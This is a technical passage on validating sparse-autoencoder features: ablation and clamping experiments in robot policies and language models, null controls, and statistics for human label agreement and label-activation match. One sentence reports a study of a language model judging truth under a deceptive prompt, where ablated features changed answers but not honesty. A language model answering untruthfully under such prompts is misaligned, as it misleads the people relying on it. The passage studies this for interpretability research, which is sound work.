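$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (\alpha - 1)\, z_i\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 ablates the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. This edit preserves the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It has no effect in states where the feature is inactive, so researchers clamp the feature to a fixed positive value to test whether it can produce an action in those states.

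They then run the later layers on $\mathbf{h}'$ and compare the new action probabilities, $\pi'$, with the old ones. The simplest measure is the difference for one action. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence combines all the actions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi'(a \mid s)}$$

The KL divergence between the action probabilities before and after ablation is 0 if they are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose the logits are 2 for "right", 1 for "up" and 0 for the other two moves, and ablating a feature lowers the logit for "right" to 1. The probability of "right" falls from 0.61 to 0.37, and the KL divergence is 0.12.

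The difference shows the direction of an effect, but it can average out to zero. In the earlier example, keys appeared equally often in all four directions, and the agent moved towards a visible key with probability 0.80. If ablating "key visible" makes all four moves equally likely, no action's average probability over these states changes, but the KL divergence is 0.67 in each state. Researchers should take either average only over the states in which the feature is active, because if a feature is active in 1% of states, averaging over the whole probe set makes its effect look a hundred times smaller.

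Any edit disturbs the network somewhat, so the effect should be compared with a null control. In the maze, researchers could pick 19 random features that are active about as often as "key visible" and whose removal changes $\mathbf{h}$ by about as much. If "key visible" were no different from them, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses this kind of control for language models, with 20 random sets of features matched for frequency and strength. In its weakest result, ablating five selected features lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, compared with about 1.7 for matched random features.

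Another check is whether the effect is specific. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the change in the intended output by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means the ablation caused general disruption.

### Suppressing features in robot policies

Jin and colleagues tested features of two policies, OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They used simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove. To find key moments, they approximated each recorded path of the robot's hand with straight lines, using the fewest points that kept the error within a set limit. They grouped similar moments within each task and kept groups that occurred in at least half of the recordings. A feature scored highly if its activation tended to spike, jump or drop within five steps of these moments.

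They compared this event-aligned ranking with two rankings by average activation, one near the key moments and one over the whole task, and with random features that were active at least once. They ablated the top five features of each ranking in OpenVLA and the top three in $\pi_{0.5}$, ablating each feature separately for the whole attempt. The table gives average success rates, with ranges where they tested several layers. $\pi_{0.5}$ has a backbone that processes images and text, and an action expert that produces the movement.

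| | No edit | Event-aligned | Active near events | Active throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ backbone | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.7–96.7% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert | 96.4% | 0–15.2% | 0–0.2% | 0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

The OpenVLA result is the best evidence for the ranking. Features whose activity changed at key moments mattered more than features that were merely very active, and three of the five accounted for nearly all of the loss. But in the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the policy collapse, so we learn little from the collapse about what a particular feature means.

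The random features were not chosen to be as active as the selected feature, so removing them may have changed the activations less. A follow-up experiment compared reducing the selected feature to 60% of its activation with moving the activations the same distance in other directions. In the action expert, success fell from 99% to 77% for the SAE feature, 79.5% for a principal component (a direction along which the activations vary a lot) and 89% for a direction chosen from a random set. Much of the damage therefore came from the size of the edit. In OpenVLA, none of these edits had a detectable effect at that strength.

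The features weren't specific to the events used to select them, either. Suppressing a feature lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 17.8 points in the task where the feature's event occurred and by 17.3 points in a different task. For the action expert, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. A name such as "releasing the bowl" would be too narrow for most of these features.

Success rates also miss smaller effects. Even when the robot succeeded both with and without the edit, ablating event-aligned features in OpenVLA moved the path of the robot's hand by an average of 4.5 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for random features.

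#### The cost of inserting the SAE

Jin and colleagues also replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without ablating anything. In OpenVLA, success fell from 68% to almost zero at layers 0, 16 and 24, and to 34.8% at layer 31. Yet the reconstructions explained at least 91% of the variance, and 99.8% or more at layers 16 and 24. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and these mistakes add up over an attempt. $\pi_{0.5}$ outputs continuous movements and kept a success rate above 95%.

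The ablations avoided this loss because they kept the original activations and added only the change from removing the feature. But at layer 31, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered success by 33 points, more than the 19 points lost by ablating an event-aligned feature. That SAE's features therefore leave out much of what the policy needs.

#### Three SAE seeds

For one set of tasks, Jin and colleagues trained three SAEs with different seeds on each policy and matched their features by decoder vector. The event-aligned rankings correlated at about 0.92 for OpenVLA and 0.89 for the action expert, but the top-five lists of any two SAEs shared at most two features. Both results can hold because a rank correlation covers the whole list of matched features. It can be high if the same features score low in each SAE, even when small differences change which features rank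 highest. One SAE may also use several features for a direction that another represents with one.

The effect of ablation was more reproducible than the choice of features. Ablating the top three features from each SAE for the action expert caused an average loss of 67 to 89 points, compared with 69 in the original experiment. This supports the claim that the method finds features the policy is sensitive to, but not that a particular feature is special. A similar loss was to be expected, since ablating almost any highly active feature of the action expert has this effect.

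### Effects with the wrong sign, and labels with the wrong cause

Ahmed and colleagues clamped features named after an upcoming movement to 1.5 times their highest recorded activation. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92 for 12 of 14 movements. Clamping other features or pushing in a random direction never raised the share by more than 0.08.

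In $\pi_{0.5}$, clamping features moved the arm opposite to the directions they were named for. Clamping the feature named for movement along +x cut the share of such steps from 0.36 to 0.06, whereas clamping random features gave 0.48. The feature did predict movement along +x, since it was active when the arm was about to move that way. Probes, simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from activations, had the same reversed sign, so the SAE wasn't the cause. Such a feature may restrain a movement and be most active when the policy is most likely to make it. Whatever the reason, a positive correlation with "right" in the maze wouldn't show that the feature makes the agent go right.

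Other features have little or no specific effect on the action. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) studies a robot policy whose activations contain information about how the scene will change. Erasing that information changed the robot's actions barely more than erasing a random part of the activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model that judged statements as true or false under a deceptive prompt. Ablating features aligned only with a probe changed the probe's output but not the model's answers. Another set of features did change the answers, switching 86 of 800 from "true" to "false" and 4 from "false" to "true". Accuracy didn't improve, so these features affected which answer the model preferred, not whether it was honest.

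Even a feature that drives the action in the expected direction can have the wrong label. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, point out that an object and its usual location vary together in the training data, so steering a single feature can't tell them apart. They recorded the activations of $\pi_{0.5}$ during one task on a physical robot and inserted them while the robot was doing another. When they moved the first task's object by 10–15 cm, the arm still went to the old location in all 50 trials, so the inserted activations specified a place and not an object. This experiment replaced whole layers, but a single feature such as "key visible" could have the same problem. If keys always lie at the right-hand end of a corridor, ablation gives the same result whether the feature detects the key or that end of the corridor, and researchers have to move the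 key to find out which.

### Scoring descriptions by their effects

Researchers usually describe features by what activates them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) also describes features by their effect on a language model's output. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description.

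To describe such a feature, they raised its activation at the end of ten prompts, and a second language model summarised which next words became more likely. They then tested the summary on 30 other prompts by letting Gemma continue each one with and without the intervention. A scoring model read each continuation and estimated how probable the description $d$ was. The intervention score is the average difference in log probability:

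$$S = \text{average of } \big[\ln p(d \mid \text{text with the edit}) - \ln p(d \mid \text{text without it})\big]$$

If the scoring model gave a description a probability of 0.02 after the edited text and 0.005 after the ordinary text, that pair would contribute $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

The intervention has to be equally strong for all features. A strong enough intervention makes the model repeat a few words regardless of the prompt, which is easy to describe whatever the feature normally does. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted each intervention until the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions reached a set value. At equal strength, features of the trained SAE scored higher than those of a random SAE, and they scored higher with their own descriptions than with descriptions shuffled between features.

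Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which measure how well a judge can use a feature's description to tell whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activated the feature. Some features that look meaningless from the inputs that activate them most may therefore have a clear effect. In the maze, a researcher might fail to name a feature from pictures but find that amplifying it always makes the agent turn back. A high intervention score shows that the description fits the effect of the edit, though the feature may never be as active in ordinary use as the edit makes it.

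### How interventions can mislead

Ablating a feature can produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. If the image shows an open passage on the right but an edit has set the "passage open on the right" feature to zero, the later layers receive contradictory information, and their response may reveal little about the network's normal behaviour. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value from another state, can be less disruptive than setting it to zero.

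In a running agent, the edit also changes which states come next. Jin and colleagues ablated one top-ranked feature in the action expert for each of 12 tasks, starting from positions where the unedited policy succeeded. Ablating the feature for the whole attempt reduced success to 16.7%, compared with 71.1% when they ablated it for only the last 30 steps. The longer ablation had more chances to disrupt actions directly, but early mistakes may also have led the robot into situations it rarely encountered. In the maze, researchers can separate these two effects by measuring the change in action probabilities on the fixed probe set before they run the edited agent.

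Ablation can miss a feature's role when another feature can take its place. Suppose two features detect a key, and the logit for "right" depends on whichever is larger. If both have the value 2, ablating either one alone leaves the logit unchanged, but ablating both removes their effect on it. Grant and colleagues found that ablating single features had no effect in 28–92% of the concept-task combinations they tested, depending on the policy, and suggest that several features carry the same concept. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that ablating one feature in a language model rarely changed behaviour the feature was known to be linked to. It therefore steers features in both directions, because adding a signal can change behaviour even when other features carry the same signal.

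Ablating a group of features is another way to look for features that back one another up. Jin and colleagues found that ablating any single feature in the $\pi_{0.5}$ backbone had little effect, but ablating 16 random features at once in its first layer reduced success on one set of tasks from 97.8% to 8%. This doesn't prove that the features back one another up, because removing 16 features is also a much larger edit. The effect of ablating a group that supposedly carries one concept needs to be compared with the effect of ablating random groups of the same size.

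Amplification has the opposite weakness, because a large enough shift along almost any direction changes the output. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) shifted the activations of a network that predicts the next frames of a video game along directions linked to the ball and the paddle. The KL divergence rose steadily with the size of the shift. The paper presents this as confirmation that the network uses these directions, but it is weak evidence because a random direction could show a similar rise. A shift along the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of an equal shift along the ball direction, which is more informative.

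Jin and colleagues also found that amplification could produce a plausible effect by chance. Multiplying one randomly chosen feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and the robot still succeeded in all 30 attempts. Someone might well have named the feature "lift height" if it had come from a ranking. In a separate test, amplifying a selected feature by the same factor raised the lift by 0.9 cm, but doubling the feature raised it by only 0.6 cm. When the robot received an unrelated instruction, amplification didn't produce a higher lift. The feature could adjust a movement already under way, but these results don't show that it causes lifting.

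### Where correlation remains useful

Correlations can help researchers choose which features to test when they can't test them all. Ablating 512 features in 10,000 maze states takes about five million partial runs of the network, which is feasible for a small agent. For a robot policy, testing each feature requires repeated attempts at whole tasks, so researchers can test only a few. The OpenVLA result shows that ranking features by recorded behaviour can find ones with larger effects than random selection does.

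When researchers have access to the network's weights, gradients often give a better shortlist. A gradient measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in each activation. Multiplying it by the planned edit estimates the edit's effect, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every feature. Guo and colleagues compared these estimates with predictions from linear probes in four language models. The gradients gave the correct sign for 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for the probes. The probes scored below 50% partly because many features were never active at the one text position the probes read, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Sets of features chosen by gradient also had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation. However, the estimates hold only for moderate edits. For most features, they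 were off by more than half when the edit was five times the feature's highest activation.

Correlation can also be enough when nobody intends to intervene on the features. Ahmed and colleagues used named features to build an alarm that detects when a robot's attempt is going wrong. These features must behave differently in failed attempts, but they don't have to cause the failure. For $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, the alarm caught 99% of failures and went off in 3% of successful attempts, even though the movement features that the team clamped in that policy pushed the arm in the direction opposite to their names.

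## Agreement between human labels, and between labels and activations

An ablation can show that a feature makes the agent more likely to go right, but not that "key visible" is the correct label for it. Researchers use people to check labels, and "human agreement" can refer either to agreement among annotators about what a feature means or to agreement between their label and the feature's activations. A label agrees with the activations if it applies to the inputs on which the feature is active and not to other inputs.

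### Agreement on a wrong label

Suppose a key is visible in 2,000 of the 10,000 maze states, and a feature is active only in the 500 states where the key is to the agent's right. Three annotators independently look at the 20 states where the feature is most active. All 20 show a key, nobody notices that it is always to the agent's right, and all three annotators write "key visible". They agree perfectly, but the feature is inactive in the other 1,500 states where a key is visible.

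Annotators can also share a habit that misleads them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) reports that people often named the topic of a text, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns.

Experts make similar mistakes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined an attention head, a component of a language model that moves information between positions in a text. Earlier researchers had labeled it a "previous-token" head. In 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label was based on one kind of sentence and is too broad for general text.

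### Tasks for annotators

Studies give annotators different tasks, and the resulting scores measure different things:

| Task | What the annotator does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Free naming | Writes a description of the feature | Whether people arrive at the same idea unprompted |
| Fixed categories | Picks from a list, such as "key", "door" or "no clear meaning" | Whether people sort features alike |
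| Rating | Gives a number for how clear the feature is | How clear the feature seems |
| Forced choice | Picks which of two inputs activates the feature | Whether people can recognise the pattern (chance level 50%) |
| Intruder test | Finds the one input in a group that doesn't activate the feature | Whether people can see what the others share (chance level 20% with five inputs) |

With free naming, someone has to decide whether "key visible" and "yellow object" count as the same name. A fixed list avoids this but can hide an error. If the list contains "key" but not "key on the right", everyone will pick "key" even when the feature responds only to keys on the right. Ratings don't show whether annotators agree on a feature's meaning, since two of them could both rate it 90 out of 100 and understand it differently.

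Intruder tests don't require features to have names. They were first used in research on topic models, programs that group words by theme, where people had to spot the word that didn't belong. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to SAE features. They highlighted the relevant tokens in four short activating texts and random tokens in the intruder. The activating texts all came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test also covered weak activations.

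Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features of a small language model and found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. On a set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87. They tended to find the same features easy, but may have had different names in mind for them. Each feature's score in this comparison came from only three to five trials.

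The difficulty of an intruder test depends on the intruder. For the feature that detects keys on the right, even an annotator who thinks the feature means "key visible" can easily spot a picture without a key. A picture with a key on the left would test whether the annotator has understood the feature.

### Agreement between two annotators

The simplest measure is percent agreement, $p_o$, the share of features for which two annotators give the same answer. Some of this agreement would occur even if they answered at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

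$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of features that the first and second annotators put in category $c$. The sum $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the annotators kept these shares but labeled independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

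Suppose two annotators decide for each of 40 features whether it has a clear meaning. They do this for two sets of features, one with an even mix of clear and unclear features and one in which most seem clear:

| | Both "yes" | Only first "yes" | Only second "yes" | Both "no" | $p_o$ | $p_e$ | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set | 18 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mostly clear set | 36 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

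In the mixed set, each annotator says "yes" half the time, so chance agreement is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and kappa is $0.4/0.5 = 0.80$. In the mostly clear set, each says "yes" 95% of the time. Chance agreement is then $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, slightly more than the observed 0.90, and kappa is $-0.005/0.095 \approx -0.05$.

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. For ordered categories, weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight:

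$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,p_{1i}\,p_{2j}}$$

The share of features that the first annotator puts in category $i$ and the second in category $j$ is $o_{ij}$. The weight $w_{ij}$ is zero when the categories are the same and grows with the distance between them. Suppose the annotators now have three options:

| | Second: clear | Second: partly clear | Second: unclear |
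|---|---|---|---|
| First: clear | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| First: partly clear | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| First: unclear | 0 | 3 | 10 |

They agree on 30 of the 40 features and never differ by more than one step. Ordinary kappa is 0.62. Weighted kappa is 0.72 if the weights equal the number of steps, and 0.81 if they equal its square. On the scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, 0.62 and 0.72 count as "substantial" agreement and 0.81 as "almost perfect", so the choice of weights can change the category. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their scale was arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted measures may suit many labelling tasks better, but that they make the values even harder to interpret.

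### More annotators and missing ratings

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of ratings per feature. If $n$ features each receive $m$ ratings, and $r_{ic}$ of those for feature $i$ choose category $c$, then

$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}, \qquad \bar P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_c \frac{r_{ic}(r_{ic}-1)}{m(m-1)}, \qquad \bar P_e = \sum_c p_c^2$$

where $p_c$ is the share of all ratings that choose category $c$. The quantity $\bar P$ is the average share of annotator pairs who agree. With three annotators and two categories, a feature contributes 1 if all three agree and 1/3 if they split two to one. If 30 of 40 features get unanimous answers, $\bar P$ is 0.83. Fleiss' kappa is then 0.67 if half of all answers are "yes", but only 0.07 if 90% are.

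With two annotators, Fleiss' formula gives Scott's pi, which uses one pooled share of "yes" answers, whereas Cohen's kappa uses a separate share for each annotator. The two measures therefore differ when one annotator says "yes" more often than the other. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares several cases in which two people agree on 60% of items. When both say "yes" to 60% of the items, Cohen's kappa is 0.17. When one says "yes" to 75% and the other to 45%, kappa rises to 0.24, even though the annotators differ more in how often they say "yes". Scott's pi is 0.17 in both cases.

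Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works for any number of annotators, for categories or numbers, and when some annotators have skipped some features. It compares the average disagreement within features, $D_o$, with the disagreement between ratings paired at random, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{1}{R}\sum_i \frac{1}{m_i - 1}\sum_{u \ne v} \delta(x_{iu}, x_{iv}), \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{R(R-1)}\sum_{x \ne y} \delta(x, y)$$

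Feature $i$ has $m_i$ ratings, $x_{iu}$ is the rating from annotator $u$, and $R$ is the total number of ratings on features with two or more ratings. The last sum runs over all ordered pairs of distinct ratings, whichever features they belong to. $\delta$ measures how far apart two ratings are. For categories, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and for numbers it is usually the squared difference. Alpha is 0.80 for the mixed set of 40 features and −0.04 for the mostly clear set, and both values are almost the same as Cohen's kappa.

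All these measures assume that each annotator gives each feature one label. But an annotator may want to give a feature two labels, or to choose between "object visible" and the narrower "key visible". *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* generalises Fleiss' kappa to such cases.

### The dispute over prevalence

Statisticians disagree about whether the kappa of −0.05 is a defect. Shankar and Bangdiwala use a table with the same proportions to illustrate a paradox described in 1990, in which people agree on most items but kappa is low. They tested several alternatives to kappa. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), defined as $2p_o - 1$, is 0.80 for both sets of 40 features because it depends only on percent agreement. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but replaces $p_e$ with $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of "yes" answers.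 AC1 is 0.89 for the mostly clear set.

Such values look more reasonable to many people who know the annotators agreed 90% of the time. In the case study *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters diagnosing avoidant personality disorder had a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.858.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that kappa should fall when nearly all the answers are the same. They also point out that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the rate at which two independent annotators would disagree, not agree. AC1 can therefore be high even when the annotators' answers are unrelated. Two annotators who each said "yes" to a random 95% of features would agree on 90.5% of them on average, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.9.

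The mostly clear set supports their argument. Each annotator said "no" to only two features, so they had to agree on at least 36 of the 40 (90%). They agreed on exactly 36, because no feature got a "no" from both.

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends a different solution, which is to report agreement separately for the two answers. If $a$ is the number of features with two "yes" answers, $d$ the number with two "no" answers, and $b$ and $c$ the two kinds of disagreement, these are

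$$P_{\text{yes}} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}, \qquad P_{\text{no}} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

Both values are 0.90 for the mixed set. For the mostly clear set, they are 0.95 and 0, and the 0 shows the failure on unclear features.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting such figures in addition to kappa. In its example, two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed in 88% of cases on whether the dog was fit for breeding, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers changed the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, but kept the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

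Studies of features should likewise report both percent agreement and kappa, and ideally the four counts. Percent agreement estimates how often a second person would give the same answer for similar features, while kappa measures whether people can tell clear features from unclear ones. Researchers can also make both answers common in the sample, for example by including sets of randomly chosen states, for which "no clear meaning" is usually the right answer. Both figures need intervals, which are wide with only 40 features.

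### Comparing a label with the activations

To find out whether a label is true, researchers have to compare it with the feature's activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat the label as a prediction of when the feature is active. Let $A$ be the set of states in which the feature is active, and $L$ the set to which the label applies. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|}$$

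$A$ is the set of states in which the feature is active, and $L$ is the set of states that fit the label. Recall is the share of $A$ that is also in $L$, and precision is the share of $L$ that is also in $A$. Tan and colleagues used the two terms the other way round because they treated the feature as a predictor of the labeled property. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, is $|A \cap L|/|A \cup L|$, and the related F1 score is $2|A \cap L|/(|A|+|L|)$. The correlation is the Pearson correlation between the feature's activations and a variable that is 1 for states in $L$ and 0 for the others.

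The table gives the scores for three labels of the feature that detects keys on the right, treating it as simply on or off:

| Label | States it fits | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Key on the right" | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Key visible" | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| "Key on the right, behind a door" | 250 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

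The correct label scores the same as the broad one on recall and the same as the narrow one on precision, but it has the highest IoU and correlation.

#### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this observation into two tests for metrics. They started with a good label for a neuron and a record of the inputs it applies to. In the missing-labels test, they randomly removed about half of those inputs, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added enough random inputs to roughly double the record. Both changes make the label worse, so a metric's score should fall. They required a drop of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons.

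Only five of 18 metrics clearly passed both tests, one that added labels and one that removed them: Pearson correlation, IoU, the F1 score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. Adding labels never lowered recall. Removing labels lowered precision for only 46% of real neurons, because random removal leaves precision unchanged on average.

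Accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and feature agree, failed both tests because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 5 of 10,000 inputs, and its label applies to exactly those 5. If the label also applied to 5 other inputs, accuracy would fall only from 100% to 99.95%, while IoU would fall from 1 to 0.5. Spearman correlation also failed both, since it mostly reflects the many inputs on which the feature is inactive and the label doesn't apply.

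These tests only set a minimum standard, so Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's last layer, which each stand for one class. They measured how well each metric ranked correct neuron-label pairs above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0 is chance. Pearson correlation had the highest average, 0.88. IoU and F1 averaged 0.81, recall 0.67 and Spearman correlation 0.09. Metrics that use activation strength tended to do better than those that need a cut-off between "active" and "inactive", because no single cut-off suits every neuron.

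#### Why top examples hide false labels

Perhaps the most common way to check a label is to show people the inputs that most strongly activate a feature and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. The label "key visible" gets a perfect score because annotators never see the 1,500 states in which a key is visible but the feature is inactive.

Some studies mix top examples with random ones, but this can still overstate how well a label matches a feature. Suppose researchers test "key visible" on 25 of the states where the feature is most active and 25 random ones. About five of the random states will contain a key, and the feature will be active in about one of those. The correlation between label and feature in this sample is about 0.85, compared with 0.46 over the whole probe set. Oikarinen and colleagues found that Pearson correlation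 passed their tests when they used all the inputs but failed the extra-labels test when they used a mixture like this.

A better sample includes inputs that fit the label, whether or not they activate the feature. To measure sensitivity, Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write 10 similar ones, and calculated the share of new texts that activated the feature. This measure is close to a label's precision, except that the new texts are meant to resemble the examples rather than fit a written description.

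A search of one SAE with about a million features found 1,347 with high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the generated texts, and 23 responded to at most a fifth. To check that the generated texts were good enough, people compared them with the originals without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

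The share of insensitive features, about 6%, may not hold for the whole SAE, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in SAEs of this size. They also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. In the maze, a "key visible" feature might be inactive whenever a separate feature for keys on the right is active.

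### Human ratings of features and neurons

Marks and colleagues used ratings to test whether SAE features are easier to understand than neurons. For each feature or neuron of a small language model, raters saw the tokens that activated it most, the next words whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated it, and several texts shaded to show its activations. The raters then described the feature or neuron and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100.

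Randomly chosen SAE features had an average rating of 52.8, compared with 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons. The SAE features with the largest effects on particular tasks averaged 62.3 for subject-verb agreement and 81.5 for inferring professions from biographies. Neurons chosen in the same way averaged 30.2 and 36.0.

The gap between SAE features and neurons is large, but the ratings measure how clear a feature seemed, not whether the descriptions were right. The averages also don't show whether two people agreed about any particular feature. The raters came from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expected randomly chosen people to vary more.

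### One label for many features

Even a correct label that everyone agrees on can be of little use for telling features apart. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand in two language models. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features.

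McCann calls this descriptive collision and measures it by how much uncertainty remains about a feature's identity once its label is known. If $n_a$ of $N$ features have label $a$, the average uncertainty in bits is

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

The uncertainty about which feature a label refers to is 0 bits if every feature has its own label. For these features it was 2.85 bits, about the same as for a choice between seven equally likely features. Notes in the original data show that some of the features labeled "plural nouns" differed. One was active in algebra, another in scientific writing, and another in several languages.

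A standard test checks whether the label "plural nouns" predicts a feature's activity. It can't detect this problem, because a label could pass even if it fit a hundred other features equally well. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. A judge sees the label and two texts, one that activates only the labeled feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and decides which text fits the label better. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, the chance level. McCann has not yet tried the score on real features.

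The 82% figure probably doesn't apply to SAE features in general. These features came largely from studies of particular behaviours, including subject–verb agreement, where many features for plural nouns are expected. McCann notes that some of the overlap could arise because a network represents the same concept in several layers, in which case the shared labels would not be mistakes. Even so, broad labels make it easier for annotators to agree. If everyone labelled every maze feature "object visible", percent agreement would be 100%, but the labels wouldn't distinguish one feature from another.

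### Vision features and annotated concepts

Image collections often come with human labels, so researchers can test features without asking anyone to name them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested SAEs trained on two image models this way. They used photographs of birds labelled with attributes such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

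For each labelled concept, the researchers searched for the group of up to three features that best matched it, counting the group as active if any of its features was active. They scored the match by F1 and subtracted the score of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with random weights. This control is necessary because a larger dictionary has more features that could match a concept by chance.

A feature that matches a concept well could still be responding to something that only accompanies the concept. The test for this used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. If the features matched to "striped belly" were active in 10% of the original pictures and 70% of the edited ones, that would add 0.6 to the score. If the features matched to "plain belly" went from being active in 80% of the pictures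 to 30%, that would add another 0.5.

Both scores dropped clearly for untrained SAEs and for random activations, but some existing metrics did not. The average MonoSemanticity score, which measures the similarity of the images that activate a feature, barely changed. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that its designers didn't intend it for judging whole SAEs. Another metric, which measures whether similar images stay close together in the SAE's representation, was higher for untrained SAEs than for trained ones.

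Features that matched a concept well didn't always respond correctly to edited pictures. For TopK SAEs on the bird pictures, match scores improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but response scores peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs tested on birds, the two scores rose together. On everyday scenes, they were almost unrelated when several features could share a concept, and negatively related when each concept had a single feature. Klotz and colleagues recommend using moderately sized dictionaries and both scores.

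### Whether human labels are a fair standard

Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as agreement with concepts that people recognise, which makes human labels the right standard by definition. But the measured agreement depends on which concepts were labelled. A feature that reliably detects blurred backgrounds would match none of the labels for the colours and patterns of birds.

Human descriptions can also be less accurate than the descriptions they are used to judge. Haklay and colleagues compared an automated system's descriptions of how parts of language models work with published accounts. In some of the cases where they differed, the system's description was more accurate, but it would have been counted as wrong if judged against the published account.

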